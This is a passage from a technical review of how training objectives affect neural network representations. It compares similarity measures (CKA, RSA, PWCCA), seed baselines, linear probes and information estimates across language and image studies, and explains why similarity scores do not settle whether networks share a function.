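On average, both methods push the weights in the same direction for a given sentence, but reinforcement learning pushes less hard when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. Its updates are also noisier because each one depends on which answer the network happens to sample.

The ten reward-trained networks averaged 96% accuracy, and their reruns were about as similar to each other as those of the supervised networks. The evidence that the two kinds differ is indirect. Representations significantly matched brain activity in four of the ten supervised networks and none of the ten reward-trained networks. If both kinds were equally likely to match, four matches would all fall in the supervised group about 4% of the time, and all in the same group, whichever it was, about 9% of the time. Comparing the representations directly, across the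 100 pairs of supervised and reward-trained networks, would be a stronger test.

These results are also a poor guide to large language models, which normally go through supervised and reinforcement learning after learning to predict text. A comparison of those later stages would have to account for a difference in training text as well as in objective, because a model usually learns from fixed examples in supervised training and from its own output in reinforcement learning.

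### Image networks trained with and without labels

In SimCLR, a self-supervised method, the network receives two altered versions of each photograph, for instance with different cropping and colours. It learns to represent the two versions similarly and different photographs differently.

*Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) compares six ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, three with SimCLR and three with labels. The comparison uses linear CKA on 10,000 test images. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, each of which adds its output to its input, and the paper compares both each block's output and the running total after each addition.

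The running totals were similar at matching depths through most of the network but diverged quickly in the last three blocks. The blocks' additions to those totals were similar only near the start of the network. Grigg and colleagues conclude that the two methods reach similar intermediate representations in different ways.

The high scores in the middle layers may also partly reflect what the networks learned in the first few blocks, because the running total carries forward whatever those blocks put into it and CKA gives the most weight to directions with high variance. Suppose that the totals in two networks share one direction with a variance of 10, and that a later block in each network adds an unrelated direction with a variance of 1. The CKA between the totals is 100/101, or 0.99, even though the later blocks have added nothing in common. Chance may have raised the scores too, since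 the researchers used ordinary CKA and treated each feature at each position as a separate unit, which gave many layers more units than there were test images.

Several differences in training besides the objective could have made the networks less alike. The SimCLR networks trained for 1,300 passes through the data and the supervised ones for 300, with different batch sizes and image alterations. The researchers also prepared the test images to match each network's training, so the two kinds of network may not have received the same pictures. These differences probably don't explain the similarity in the middle layers, but they could explain part of the divergence at the end of the networks.

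Further tests link that divergence to the objectives. In the last blocks, the supervised networks' representations quickly came to resemble the class labels, while the SimCLR networks' representations became less sensitive to alterations of the image. Each objective rewards the property its networks developed, and a difference in training length or batch size alone would not obviously produce these properties. In both kinds of network, a linear classifier could identify the classes more accurately at each successive depth, so SimCLR had not discarded the classes despite the divergence.

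Grigg and colleagues used their reruns mainly to check that the pattern of similarity between layers was stable, not to calculate the gap between the seed baseline and the between-objective similarity. With three seeds per objective, a permutation test could not have given a p-value below 1/10. The study is therefore better evidence for a pattern across depth than for the size of the effect.

### Do self-supervised methods differ from each other?

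Gwilliam and Shrivastava (2022), in *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised*, compared a supervised ResNet-50 with six trained on ImageNet without labels, each by a different method. Like Grigg and colleagues, they found that the early and middle layers were fairly similar and the last layers clearly differed. By CKA, some self-supervised networks were less similar to each other than the supervised network was to the one trained with DeepCluster, which sorts images into clusters and learns to predict each image's cluster.

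The researchers used published networks and had no reruns that differed only in seed. The closest substitute was a group of SimCLR networks trained for between 100 and 1,000 passes through the data. The 800-pass network was more similar to the others in this group than to a network trained by any other self-supervised method. If each SimCLR network came from a separate run, the differences within the group reflect both seed and training length, so these two factors alone are unlikely to explain the distance between SimCLR and the other methods.

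But the published networks also differed in other settings, and some of these had large effects. A network trained with SwAV, another clustering method, was more similar to a DeepCluster network with the same batch size and cropping than to a SwAV network trained with a smaller batch. For these two methods, at least, the settings made more difference than the choice of method. Gwilliam and Shrivastava decided against retraining all the networks under one set of conditions because any such set would favour some methods. That is reasonable for comparing the methods' performance, but it means the similarity scores can't isolate the effect of the objective.

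Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained their own networks for *On the Duality Between Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* and got a different result. Networks trained with different self-supervised methods were about as similar as networks trained with the same one, partly because the methods' objectives are mathematically almost equivalent.

All of these methods reward a network for representing two versions of an image alike. To stop it from giving every image the same representation, they add a penalty of one of two kinds:

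- **Contrasting images.** The penalty grows when different images have similar outputs. SimCLR works in roughly this way.
- **Contrasting units.** The penalty grows when different units carry overlapping information. A method called VICReg works in this way.

Let Z be the matrix of outputs during training, with one row per image and one column per unit. The table ZZᵀ contains the dot products between images, and ZᵀZ contains those between units. In simplified form, each penalty is the sum of the squared entries off the diagonal of one of these tables. The two tables always have the same total when the diagonals are included, so

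image penalty + squared diagonal of ZZᵀ = unit penalty + squared diagonal of ZᵀZ

For example, take three images with outputs (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The squared entries of ZZᵀ add up to 10, and the diagonal accounts for 6 of that, so the image penalty is 4. The squared entries of ZᵀZ also add up to 10, but the diagonal accounts for 8, so the unit penalty is 2. The diagonals depend only on the lengths of the rows and columns of Z. If training could fix both sets of lengths, the penalties would differ by a constant, so reducing one would reduce the other by the same amount. Real methods fix at most one set, so the equivalence is approximate.

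To test this in practice, Garrido and colleagues changed VICReg into SimCLR in steps. They first changed how the penalties add up, then switched from contrasting units to contrasting images, and finally adopted SimCLR's way of choosing pairs of images. A linear classifier using the representations from the first three versions identified 67.9% to 68.1% of ImageNet images correctly. SimCLR reached 66.3% with its original settings and 68.6% after tuning.

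They then used linear CKA to compare three networks for each method. The three had different output sizes (1,024, 2,048 and 8,192), so they differed in more than the random seed. If output size affects the representation, the same-method baseline will be too low. Pairs of networks trained with the same method always differed in output size, while only two thirds of the pairs from any two methods did. This imbalance could hide a small effect of the objective, though an effect as large as those in the language studies would probably still have been visible. Leaving out the cross-method pairs with equal output sizes would remove the imbalance.

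Garrido and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Gwilliam and Shrivastava to training settings. The published networks had been trained with different alterations to the images and different projectors, which are small extra networks used only during training to process the output. The results for SwAV and DeepCluster support the idea that settings matter. But the two studies also covered different methods, with SimCLR the main one in common. Garrido and colleagues showed that closely related objectives give similar networks under similar conditions, but this doesn't establish that clustering images and contrasting them would also give similar networks. Training both kinds of network in the same way, with several seeds each, would test that directly.

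### True labels and random labels

Morcos and colleagues trained five image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with randomly shuffled labels, changing nothing else. The second five all received the same shuffled labels, so they had the same objective, but they could reach it only by memorising each image's label. Both groups learned their training labels almost perfectly.

In the early layers, PWCCA showed no difference between the groups. In the later layers, the true-label networks were the most similar to each other, and the random-label networks were no more similar to each other than to the true-label networks.

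Whether the objective seems to matter therefore depends on the baseline. The between-objective similarity matches the similarity between reruns on random labels but is clearly different from the similarity between reruns on true labels. Using the average of the two baselines halves this difference.

Networks trained on random labels differ from those trained on true labels in more than how much they vary between reruns. Suppose, with invented scores, that similarity in the later layers is 0.80 among true-label networks, 0.50 among random-label networks, and 0.50 between the two groups. If the random-label networks were only more scattered around the same typical representation, the similarity between the groups would be √(0.80 × 0.50), or about 0.63. The lower score suggests that the true-label networks share whatever the random-label networks have in common, to the same degree, and also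 have something further in common with each other. The calculation is exact for CKA and RSA but only a rough guide for PWCCA.

A plausible reason is that networks trained on true labels can learn features shared by many images of the same class, whatever the seed. Random labels don't correspond to such features, so each network may memorise them differently.

Networks in the same group gave almost identical outputs on the training images, because they had learned the same labels, but only the true-label networks did so on new images. Comparing outputs on the training images alone would have missed the difference in how consistently the two groups learned.

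### Why the results differ

The table lists the comparisons together. The scores come from different measures, so their sizes are not comparable from one row to the next.

| Study | Measure | Seed baseline | Between objectives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | PWCCA distance | small (graph only) | much larger (graph only) | objective outweighs seed, but context and training length also vary |
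| Yang and colleagues, prediction and grammar | RSA | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.08 | very large gap, but training sentences also differ |
| Yang and colleagues, grammar and combined | RSA | 0.76 and 0.78, grammar networks only | 0.36 and 0.54 | gap with the same training sentences |
| Grigg and colleagues | linear CKA | three seeds per objective (graphs only) | high in the middle, falling at the end | objectives diverge in the last blocks |
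| Gwilliam and Shrivastava | linear CKA | none | fairly high until the last layer | cannot separate objective from settings |
| Garrido and colleagues | linear CKA | high, with different output sizes | about the same | no clear gap between related objectives |
| Morcos and colleagues | PWCCA | higher for true labels than random ones | same as for random labels | gap in later layers, compared with true labels |

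Depth may explain part of the contrast between the language and image results. In ResNet-50, the two objectives diverged in the last 3 of 16 blocks. The transformers that Yang and colleagues trained have only two layers, so both are close to the output. If an objective mainly affects the layers closest to the output, changing it would alter every layer of a shallow network but only the last layers of a deep one. Repeating the grammar experiment with 12-layer transformers, for example, would test this. If their first few layers were as similar across objectives as across seeds, much of the large gap in the original networks would be due to their having only two layers.

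Some pairs of objectives also differ much more than others. Predicting a word and judging a sentence require different outputs, whereas the penalties in VICReg and SimCLR are nearly interchangeable. In the experiment with coloured shapes and digits, two networks' representations were more similar when their labels overlapped more. A small gap between closely related objectives is therefore consistent with a large gap between distant ones.

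Most of these studies changed other things along with the objective. The two cleanest comparisons are between true and random labels, which kept the images and architecture the same, and between the grammar and combined networks, which kept the training sentences the same. Both found a gap, so the effect of the objective is probably not just a by-product of different data or settings. They are less useful for estimating the usual size of the effect, because random labels are an extreme case and the combined network was not rerun.

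## Finding out what the objective changed

A gap between the seed baseline and the between-objective similarity shows that the objective changed the representations, but not how. To find out, a researcher can identify the layers and inputs where the gap is largest, then measure how much information each representation contains about a property of the input, such as the current word or the shape of an object.

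These measurements also require training networks with different seeds, because the seed might explain why one next-word network reveals less about the current word than one translation network. The test is simpler than for similarity scores because each network has its own value. With five networks per objective, the smallest possible p-value is again 1/126, which occurs when all five values for one objective are higher than all five for the other.

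### Which layers and which inputs

Comparing each layer with the next one in the same network shows where the representation changes most. Voita and colleagues used PWCCA to make this comparison in their translation, next-word and masked-word networks. In the translation networks, the change from layer to layer shrank steadily from bottom to top. It did not shrink steadily in the other two kinds, perhaps because they have to turn a description of the input into a prediction.

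The researchers then repeated the comparison on groups of words. Frequent words changed more than rare ones in the translation and next-word networks, although in the next-word networks the difference shrank towards the top layers. In the masked-word networks, rare words seemed to need more change in the upper layers, where the network restores the exact word.

They also measured how much each word influences the rest of its sentence by stopping the other words from using it at one layer and calculating how far the other words' representations moved. Rare words had an extreme influence in the first layer of the translation networks and in every layer of the next-word networks, but not in the lower layers of the masked-word networks.

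Masked-word training changes the objective but also corrupts the input, and the corruption probably explains this difference. When Voita and colleagues trained new translation and next-word networks with 10% of the input words replaced at random, the extreme influence of rare words disappeared.

### How much a layer reveals about the current word

The analyses so far all rely on PWCCA, which shows how much a representation changes but not what it contains. To measure the content, Voita and colleagues estimated the mutual information between a word and its representation, meaning how much uncertainty about the word disappears once the representation is known:

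1. They took the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces and collected the activations for 5 million occurrences of them, at every layer of each kind of network.
2. They sorted the activations at each layer into 10,000 clusters of nearby points.
3. They calculated how well the cluster predicts the word.

Suppose half of the occurrences are "is" and half are "was", so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If every cluster contains only one of the words, the mutual information is 1 bit. If every cluster is a 90:10 mixture, it is 0.53 bits, and if every cluster is half and half, it is 0.

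Information about the input word changed differently across layers under each of the three objectives. It fell from layer to layer in the next-word networks, fell much more slowly in the translation networks, and fell at first in the masked-word networks before recovering in the top two layers. As information about the input word fell in the next-word and masked-word networks, information about the word the network has to output rose.

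A second test, which used neither PWCCA nor clusters, measured how often the nearest neighbours of a word's occurrence were occurrences of the same word. For each word in a sample, the researchers mixed 1,000 of its occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of the ten words most easily confused with it, so about 10% of neighbours would match by chance. The curves closely resembled those for mutual information.

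The same method works for other properties. Nearest neighbours tended to come from similar positions in the sentence, and this lasted longest in the translation networks. In the next-word networks, the previous word came to matter less and the following word more. The researchers found a similar shift in grammar using labels that describe how a word combines with the phrases to its left and right. The next-word networks first built up the left-hand part of the label, then lost it as the right-hand part emerged.

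These findings also held across reruns. Voita and colleagues give no figures for how much the reruns varied, so the shapes of the curves are better evidence than small differences in height.

### Why lost information may still be there

These curves can fall even if the network still encodes the word. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 0.1 for "is" and −0.1 for "was", while the second is 10 or −10 depending on the context. Sorting the points into two clusters would separate the contexts, and each cluster would contain the two words in equal numbers. The estimated mutual information would be 0, although the sign of the first unit always identifies the word.

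*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) argues that, in networks without added noise, the estimates earlier studies made by dividing activations into bins track how tightly the representations cluster, not how much information the layer has lost. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a review, agrees that these estimates are useful as a measure of clustering.

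Many language models lose almost no exact information about their input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard next-word transformer, two different texts almost never produce the same activations at the last token. Billions of comparisons in six language models found no exception. The paper's algorithm recovers the text one token at a time, by trying tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the recorded activations.

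The proof doesn't cover translation encoders or masked-word networks, and it assumes smooth activation functions, which the original transformer design used by Voita and colleagues lacks. But it shows that a word's identity can be fully preserved even as it becomes harder to extract. The recovery in the masked-word networks also has two possible explanations. The upper layers may gather information about the word from the rest of the sentence, as Voita and colleagues suggest, or they may amplify a trace of it that was present all along.

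Exact mutual information is of little use for comparing objectives. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* notes that every layer of a fully invertible network holds all the information in the input. Two invertible networks trained on different objectives therefore hold the same information about their inputs, however different their representations look. They can still differ in how easy that information is to read.

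### Invariance and class labels in image networks

A researcher can also test directly for properties that an objective rewards. Grigg and colleagues used two such tests to link the divergence between SimCLR and supervised networks in the final layers to the networks' training objectives.

SimCLR rewards invariance to image alterations. To measure this invariance, the researchers made two copies of the test images with different random alterations and computed the CKA between a layer's representations of the two copies. In the SimCLR networks, this score rose with depth, most of all in the last few layers. In the supervised networks, it started high, fell through most of the network and rose slightly near the end. Each network received the kind of alterations used in its own training, which were milder for the supervised networks. Milder alterations should have made invariance easier, so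 they can't explain why the supervised networks were less invariant.

The researchers also computed the CKA between each layer and the class labels, which is high when images of the same class lie close together and different classes lie apart. This score rose with depth in both kinds of network, but much faster in the last blocks of the supervised ones. Training a network to ignore alterations to images thus also separated the classes to some extent, but training it to classify did not produce the same invariance to alterations.

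Neither test requires matching layers across networks. Both still use CKA, however, so a score may rise because a property accounts for more of the variance, even if the layer contains no more information about it.

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests more directly whether a property is readable. The researcher freezes the network, records its activations, and trains a classifier that scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of those activations. The classifier's accuracy on new inputs shows how well a linear readout can recover the property.

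Hermann and Lampinen show why probes of trained networks should be compared with probes of untrained ones. They used images of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. In an untrained AlexNet, a probe on the last convolutional layer identified each letter more than 60% of the time, where chance was 4.3%. In a second set of images, a probe could read the object's colour perfectly before any training. Training a network to report one feature generally made that feature easier to read and the others harder, but probes could usually still read the others at above-chance accuracy. The objectives therefore changed how readable each feature was, rather than whether it was present.

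*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the well-known shortcomings of probes. A probe may rely on something correlated with the property of interest. For example, many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe may predict the part of speech just by recognising the word. Accuracies for different properties are also hard to compare. In a speech network studied in *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026), probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this does not show that the speaker has more influence on the representation.

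Shen and colleagues address both problems by reversing the direction of prediction. They predict the activations from a set of known properties, remove one property, and measure how much the error grows:

contribution = unexplained variance without the property − unexplained variance with all properties

If removing the part of speech makes no difference while the words remain, it adds nothing beyond the words. The researchers also used ordinary probes to compare a general speech network with versions fine-tuned to transcribe speech or identify speakers. Speaker identity became easier to decode towards the later layers of the general and speaker-identification networks, but harder in the transcription network. They tested one network of each kind, and repeated runs differed only in which moments of the recordings they sampled, so the results have no baseline for the effect of the random seed.

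Probes also can't show whether the network uses the information they detect, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) demonstrate this in *Pretty Linear Liars* with Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained probes to predict a person's year of birth from the model's activations for the person's name. To test a probe, they replaced the part of one person's activations that the probe reads with the corresponding part of another person's. If the model uses that part, its prediction of the first person's birth decade should move towards the second person's.

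An ordinary probe predicted the year more accurately than one with a penalty on large weights, with errors of 0.07 and 0.25. But replacing the part read by the ordinary probe left the model's predictions as far from the second person's decade as doing nothing (a squared error of 13.7). With the penalised probe, the error fell to 7.1. The formula for a probe's weight on each principal component explains the difference:

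weight = covariance with the property / (variance + penalty / number of examples)

Without a penalty on large weights, a component with almost no variance can get an enormous weight from a tiny, accidental covariance. The researchers scored the probes on the same 8,000 examples used to fit them, so some of the ordinary probe's accuracy came from overfitting. But the same failure occurred in a small transformer where they used every possible input up to a certain length, so overfitting to a sample isn't the whole explanation. It is therefore safer to use the penalty when comparing objectives, and to apply the same procedure to every network.

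### Loud and quiet features

Two features can matter equally to a network's output and still account for very different shares of the variance in its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two unrelated features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new lists. But in *Representation biases*, a later discussion of these experiments, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over half of the variance in the last layer before the output, while the hard one explained only about 5%.

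The networks used both features. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse a network's answer about one feature on every input, without affecting its answer about the other, by shifting the activations along the first feature's direction. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller shift, as expected from its smaller variance.

An example shows what this does to a similarity score. Suppose images contain red or blue dots, and the number of dots is odd or even. One network learns to report both facts. Its first unit is 3 for red and −3 for blue, and its second is 1 for odd and −1 for even. Two other networks learn only one fact each and have one unit for it. With all four combinations equally common, the results are:

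| Network trained on | Probe accuracy, colour | Probe accuracy, odd or even | CKA with the network trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Colour only | 100% | 50% | 0.99 |
| Odd or even only | 50% | 100% | 0.11 |

Colour has nine times the variance of the other feature, so it almost completely determines the CKA score (9/√82, or 0.99). If reruns of the network trained on both facts also scored 0.99, CKA would show no effect of removing the second task. Procrustes distance is less extreme, but it also places the colour network closer, at 0.32 compared with 1.17 for the other network.

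Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) explain in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* why two layers can score high despite such a difference. Linear CKA equals the average agreement between the two layers' best linear readouts over many random tasks, when large readout weights are penalized. A low-variance feature takes large weights to read out, so it contributes little to the average. Two layers can therefore agree well on average but disagree completely on one task.

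Several factors affect how much of a representation's variance a feature takes up. Networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned earlier tend to take up more variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the easy feature still took up more variance, but by a smaller margin. Features present in only 10% of the training examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. In transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier ones generally took up more variance.

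A network can also compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. To check whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, it can check that at least one is 1 but not both, or check the two possible cases separately. The intermediate steps may differ between reruns. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of its inputs, the gap disappeared.

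The bias towards easy features has exceptions. In one experiment, image networks with ResNet's shortcut connections represented shape most strongly, although colour was easier to learn. Training with dropout and the Adam optimiser could also leave the hard feature represented slightly more strongly than the easy one. A researcher therefore can't safely predict from difficulty alone which features a network will represent most strongly.

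Hard features also make the seed baseline harder to interpret. In these experiments, two networks trained on the same hard features were sometimes less similar to each other than to networks trained only on easy ones. The reruns all solved the task, so the low baseline doesn't mean that they learned it unreliably. With RSA or CKA, the similarity between two objectives can exceed the baseline for one of them, but apart from sampling error it can't exceed the average of the two baselines.

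If researchers know which feature dominates the similarity score, they can compare the networks on images where that feature is constant. On red images alone, the network trained on both colour and odd-or-even has a CKA of 1 with the odd-or-even network, while the colour network gives every image the same activations and shares nothing with the network trained on both. Comparing images within a single category works the same way, because differences between categories can no longer dominate the score.

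A measure that ignores variance is a less reliable remedy because, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, many directions in a layer are only noise, and the measure would give them as much weight as the features. Deliberately changing the activations does not solve the problem by itself either, because researchers usually choose which features to alter with methods that favour high-variance features. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of what the network does and looking for the representation behind each ability. To compare two objectives, this means listing what each network must output and testing both networks for every item.

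### When "different information" is justified

Whether two representations hold the same information depends on how someone reads them. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make this precise with usable information. For a given kind of readout, such as all linear classifiers, it is

usable information = lowest prediction error without the representation − lowest prediction error with it

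where cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, measures the error. A more flexible kind of readout can reveal similarity that a stricter one misses. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image networks, the match always improved when the researchers allowed any linear mapping instead of only rotation and rescaling.

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) uses two small networks to show how much the readout matters. Each network has four units that respond to compass directions, and each unit responds most strongly to its preferred direction. In network A the preferred directions are north, east, south and west. In network B they are the four directions halfway between those. A linear readout can recover the exact direction from either network, but when CKA is computed on north, east, south and west, it is only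 0.82.

The networks still differ for another linear readout. A weighted sum of the units can separate north and south from east and west in network A, but not in network B, because there the activations for north and south add up to the same totals as those for east and west. A nonlinear readout could make the distinction in both. So the networks hold the same information about direction, but some of it is available to a linear readout only in network A.

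The claim that two objectives led to different information is therefore justified only if the researcher can say what the information is and how it was read, and if:

- the difference between the objectives is larger than the variation among reruns of each,
- a comparison with untrained networks shows what training added or suppressed,
- correlated properties and other differences in training do not explain the result,
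- more flexible readouts also fail to find the information, if the claim is that it is missing and not just harder to read.

A related test is to train a readout on the activations of both networks. If this readout predicts a property better than one trained on network B alone, network A adds usable information. The improvement should be larger than the improvement from adding a rerun of B with a different seed.

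By this standard, Voita and colleagues have good evidence that the objectives differ in how strongly the current word determines which activations lie close together. They have not shown that the next-word networks discard the word's identity. Linear probes trained on every rerun could show whether it can still be recovered.

Hermann and Lampinen come closer to showing that information is missing. They trained networks on labels that depended on an easy and a hard feature, with five runs per condition. Probes could decode the hard feature reliably only from networks that used it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Probes could still decode single input entries belonging to the hard feature about 80% of the time, so the networks had kept much of the information needed to compute it. But they lacked the combination of those entries that makes up the hard feature, at least in any form these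 probes could decode.

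## Why a similarity score does not settle whether function is shared

A network's function is the output it gives for each input. Two networks can have the same function but different representations, or similar representations but different functions. So whether or not the between-objective similarity differs from the seed baseline, the comparison doesn't show whether the networks have the same function.

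### The same outputs from different representations

The simplest example is a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step between them. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived a formula for every set of weights with which such a network can solve a task. If W₁ contains the lower weights and W₂ the upper ones, an input x produces the hidden representation W₁x and the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix M,

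W₂W₁ = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)

Multiplying the lower weights by M changes the hidden representation, and multiplying the upper weights by M⁻¹ cancels the change before it reaches the output.

The earlier networks A and B, with the cat, dog, car and truck, can be related in this way. Suppose the first input is 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, the second is 1 for small things and −1 for large ones, and the network has to output both numbers unchanged:

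| | Lower weights | Cat's hidden representation | Upper weights | Cat's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 and 1 | (2, 1) | 0.5 and 1 | (1, 1) |
| Network B | 1 and 2 | (1, 2) | 1 and 0.5 | (1, 1) |

Here M halves the first hidden unit and doubles the second. The two networks give the same output for every input, yet their CKA is 0.47.

A layer can also carry information that the network never uses. Suppose we add a third unit to network A and give it an outgoing weight of zero. The unit's activation is 10 for images with a light background and −10 for images with a dark one. If background is unrelated to the other two properties, the CKA between the old and new versions of A is about 0.04, even though their outputs are identical.

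### Constraints that restore agreement

Whether networks with the same function must have similar representations depends on what else training favours. Braun and colleagues distinguish four groups of solutions:

- **Any solution** that minimises the training error. The hidden representation is almost arbitrary. In one example, they arranged the points for a set of items into the shape of an elephant.
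- **Solutions with the smallest overall map**, meaning the smallest sum of squared entries in W₂W₁. This limits how the network responds to kinds of input it never saw in training, but the hidden representation is as free as before.
- **Solutions with the smallest weights**, meaning the smallest sum of squared entries in W₁ and W₂ separately. All of these have the same hidden representation apart from rotation, so the CKA between any two is 1.
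- **Solutions with the smallest activations and upper weights.** These also agree with each other apart from rotation.

In both network A and network B, the squared weights add up to 6.25. The smallest possible total for this task is 4, and reaching it requires equal variance for the two distinctions, so neither network belongs to the third group.

The last two groups can have different representations. Suppose the first input is now 4 or −4, while the outputs stay at 1 and −1. A solution with the smallest weights gives the animal–vehicle distinction four times the variance of the size distinction, as in network A, while one with the smallest activations gives the two distinctions equal variance. The CKA between these solutions is 0.86, even though both compute the same function.

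Robustness to noise constrains the hidden representation when the noise is in the weights, but not when it is in the inputs. With input noise, the expected error depends only on W₂W₁. With weight noise, it also depends on the hidden representation, because large activations amplify errors in the upper weights and large upper weights amplify errors in the lower ones. For suitably scaled weight noise, the most robust solutions are exactly those in the fourth group. Good performance on new data does not constrain the representation this way, since a network can reach the lowest possible test error with many different hidden representations.

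Braun and colleagues found that a nonlinear network's representations can also change while its predictions stay the same. The network had 1,024 hidden units and was trained to recognise handwritten digits. They changed its activations for 1,024 images until the activations together formed a picture of two elephants, yet the predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. In separate tests, they rescaled units, added unused ones or duplicated existing ones without changing the network's outputs. All three changes made accuracy more sensitive to noise in the weights, but duplication had the smallest effect because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

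These results show which solutions exist but not which of them training reaches. Gradient descent is often biased towards solutions with small weights, especially when it starts from small weights, and this may be one reason reruns agree as well as they do. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can therefore also affect similarity scores without affecting the task, so it should be the same for both objectives wherever possible.

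### Symmetries that leave the choice to the seed

Sometimes the task itself allows several equally good representations. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth illustrated this with their two networks of compass-direction units, then tested whether training alone produces such differences. They trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated versions of one handwritten character. In each network, hidden units came to respond to different ranges of angles, spaced around the circle. The task treats all angles alike, so nothing determines where the first range begins.

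Among networks with 15 active units, CKA fell as the difference between these starting angles grew (correlation −0.91), but the starting angle had no clear relation to reconstruction error (correlation 0.03). Much of the variation in similarity between these reruns therefore came from a choice that had no clear effect on performance.

Using more units can reduce the effect. In the idealised version, n units each respond to half the circle. When n is a multiple of 4, the similarity between the representations of two inputs can vary by (2/n) × tan(π/n) depending on the starting angle, which is 0.5 for four units and about 0.02 for sixteen. A wide layer doesn't always reduce the effect, though, because training sometimes aligned 15 units into four directions or silenced all but four of them.

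This matters when two objectives differ in symmetry. A network trained to reconstruct an image at any angle can start its ranges anywhere, while one trained to distinguish upright from sideways images may have to start them at particular angles. The second objective could then have a higher seed baseline simply because the starting angles vary less between seeds.

### Moving a few points

CKA can also change greatly when only some of the points move. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered a layer and an altered copy of it. In the copy, a share ρ of the points stays in place and all the others move the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, the CKA between the layer and its copy approaches

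ρ / (1 − ρ) × (squared length of the average unmoved point / average squared length of all points) × √(effective dimension)

where the original points are centred. The reason is that the distance between the moved and unmoved points comes to account for nearly all the variance in the copy. CKA then measures little more than how strongly the original layer separates those same two groups.

The formula also covers a single outlier, because moving every point but one has the same effect, after centring, as moving that one point the opposite way. With 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 25, moving one point of average length far enough would lower CKA to about 5/10,000, or 0.0005.

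Such a move need not affect the output. It may be in a direction that has no effect on the next layer, or it may take the points further from the boundary between two classes. Davari and colleagues tested the second possibility on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using its activations for 10,000 images in the last layer before the output. They moved the activations for all the images of one class without crossing any class boundary. CKA quickly fell to almost 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort over 90% of the images correctly both before and after the move. Moving the activations for just one image also lowered CKA, but they had to be moved much further.

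They then trained a network to change the CKA scores between its own layers while keeping its outputs as close as possible to the originals. Accuracy started at 85.9% and was 85.5% after they made all the layers similar to each other and 85.4% after they made them all dissimilar. They also made the table of scores look like a Christmas tree. In the last hidden layer of the network with similar layers, they found that training had shifted the representations of a group of images from a single class, much as in the formula.

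These experiments manipulated CKA deliberately, so they show what can happen, not how often it happens in ordinary comparisons of objectives. But outliers also occur naturally. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few dominant inputs caused the high CKA between the later layers of large networks. A simple check is to remove the inputs with the largest activations and recompute both the seed baseline and the between-objective similarity. Measuring mutual nearest neighbours is also useful, because when a whole class moves together, its images usually keep the same neighbours.

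### Similar representations with different functions

Two networks can have identical representations and compute different functions. For example, we can take two copies of network A and set their upper weights so that one copy's output depends only on the first hidden unit and the other's depends only on the second. The first copy then distinguishes animals from vehicles, and the second distinguishes small things from large ones. Their hidden layers have a CKA of 1, but we learn nothing about the output of one copy from the output of the other.

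This is consistent with a proof by Almudévar and Ortega that two representations with the same information about the input also have the same information about every task whose answer depends only on the input. Their result concerns what the best possible readout could extract, while the two copies differ in what their own upper weights extract. The proof also requires exactly the same information, which a high CKA score doesn't guarantee.

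Representations can also look alike because of the test inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, trained two kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 that relied on entirely different features:

1. They trained a network on the ordinary photographs and measured how far apart it placed the ten categories.
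2. They chose ten pixel positions, one per category, so that categories the network placed close together also had pixels close together.
3. They added the matching pixel to every photograph and trained a second network on the result.

The second network learned to use only the pixel. It classified images perfectly when the pixel was present and did little better than chance when it was absent. The first network did not use the pixel. Yet on test images with the pixel, the RSA score between these two networks was about as high as the score between two networks trained normally.

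A seed baseline would not have revealed this difference, because the score between the two kinds of network was close to that baseline. Changing the test inputs revealed it, because the score was low on photographs without the pixel. The score was also much lower than the original when the researchers placed the pixels so that the distances between them did not follow those between the categories.

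Because their careful arrangement of the pixels might be unlikely to occur by accident, Dujmović and colleagues ran another experiment in which they based the arrangement only on the natural hierarchy of the categories. They placed the pixels for living things near each other, with those for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. A network that relied on these pixels matched human brain activity as well as a normally trained network did. Many real features follow such a hierarchy. Cats and dogs, for example, are more like each other than like ships in shape, colour and texture, so a network that uses shape and one that uses texture could arrange the categories similarly. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that this explains any published result.

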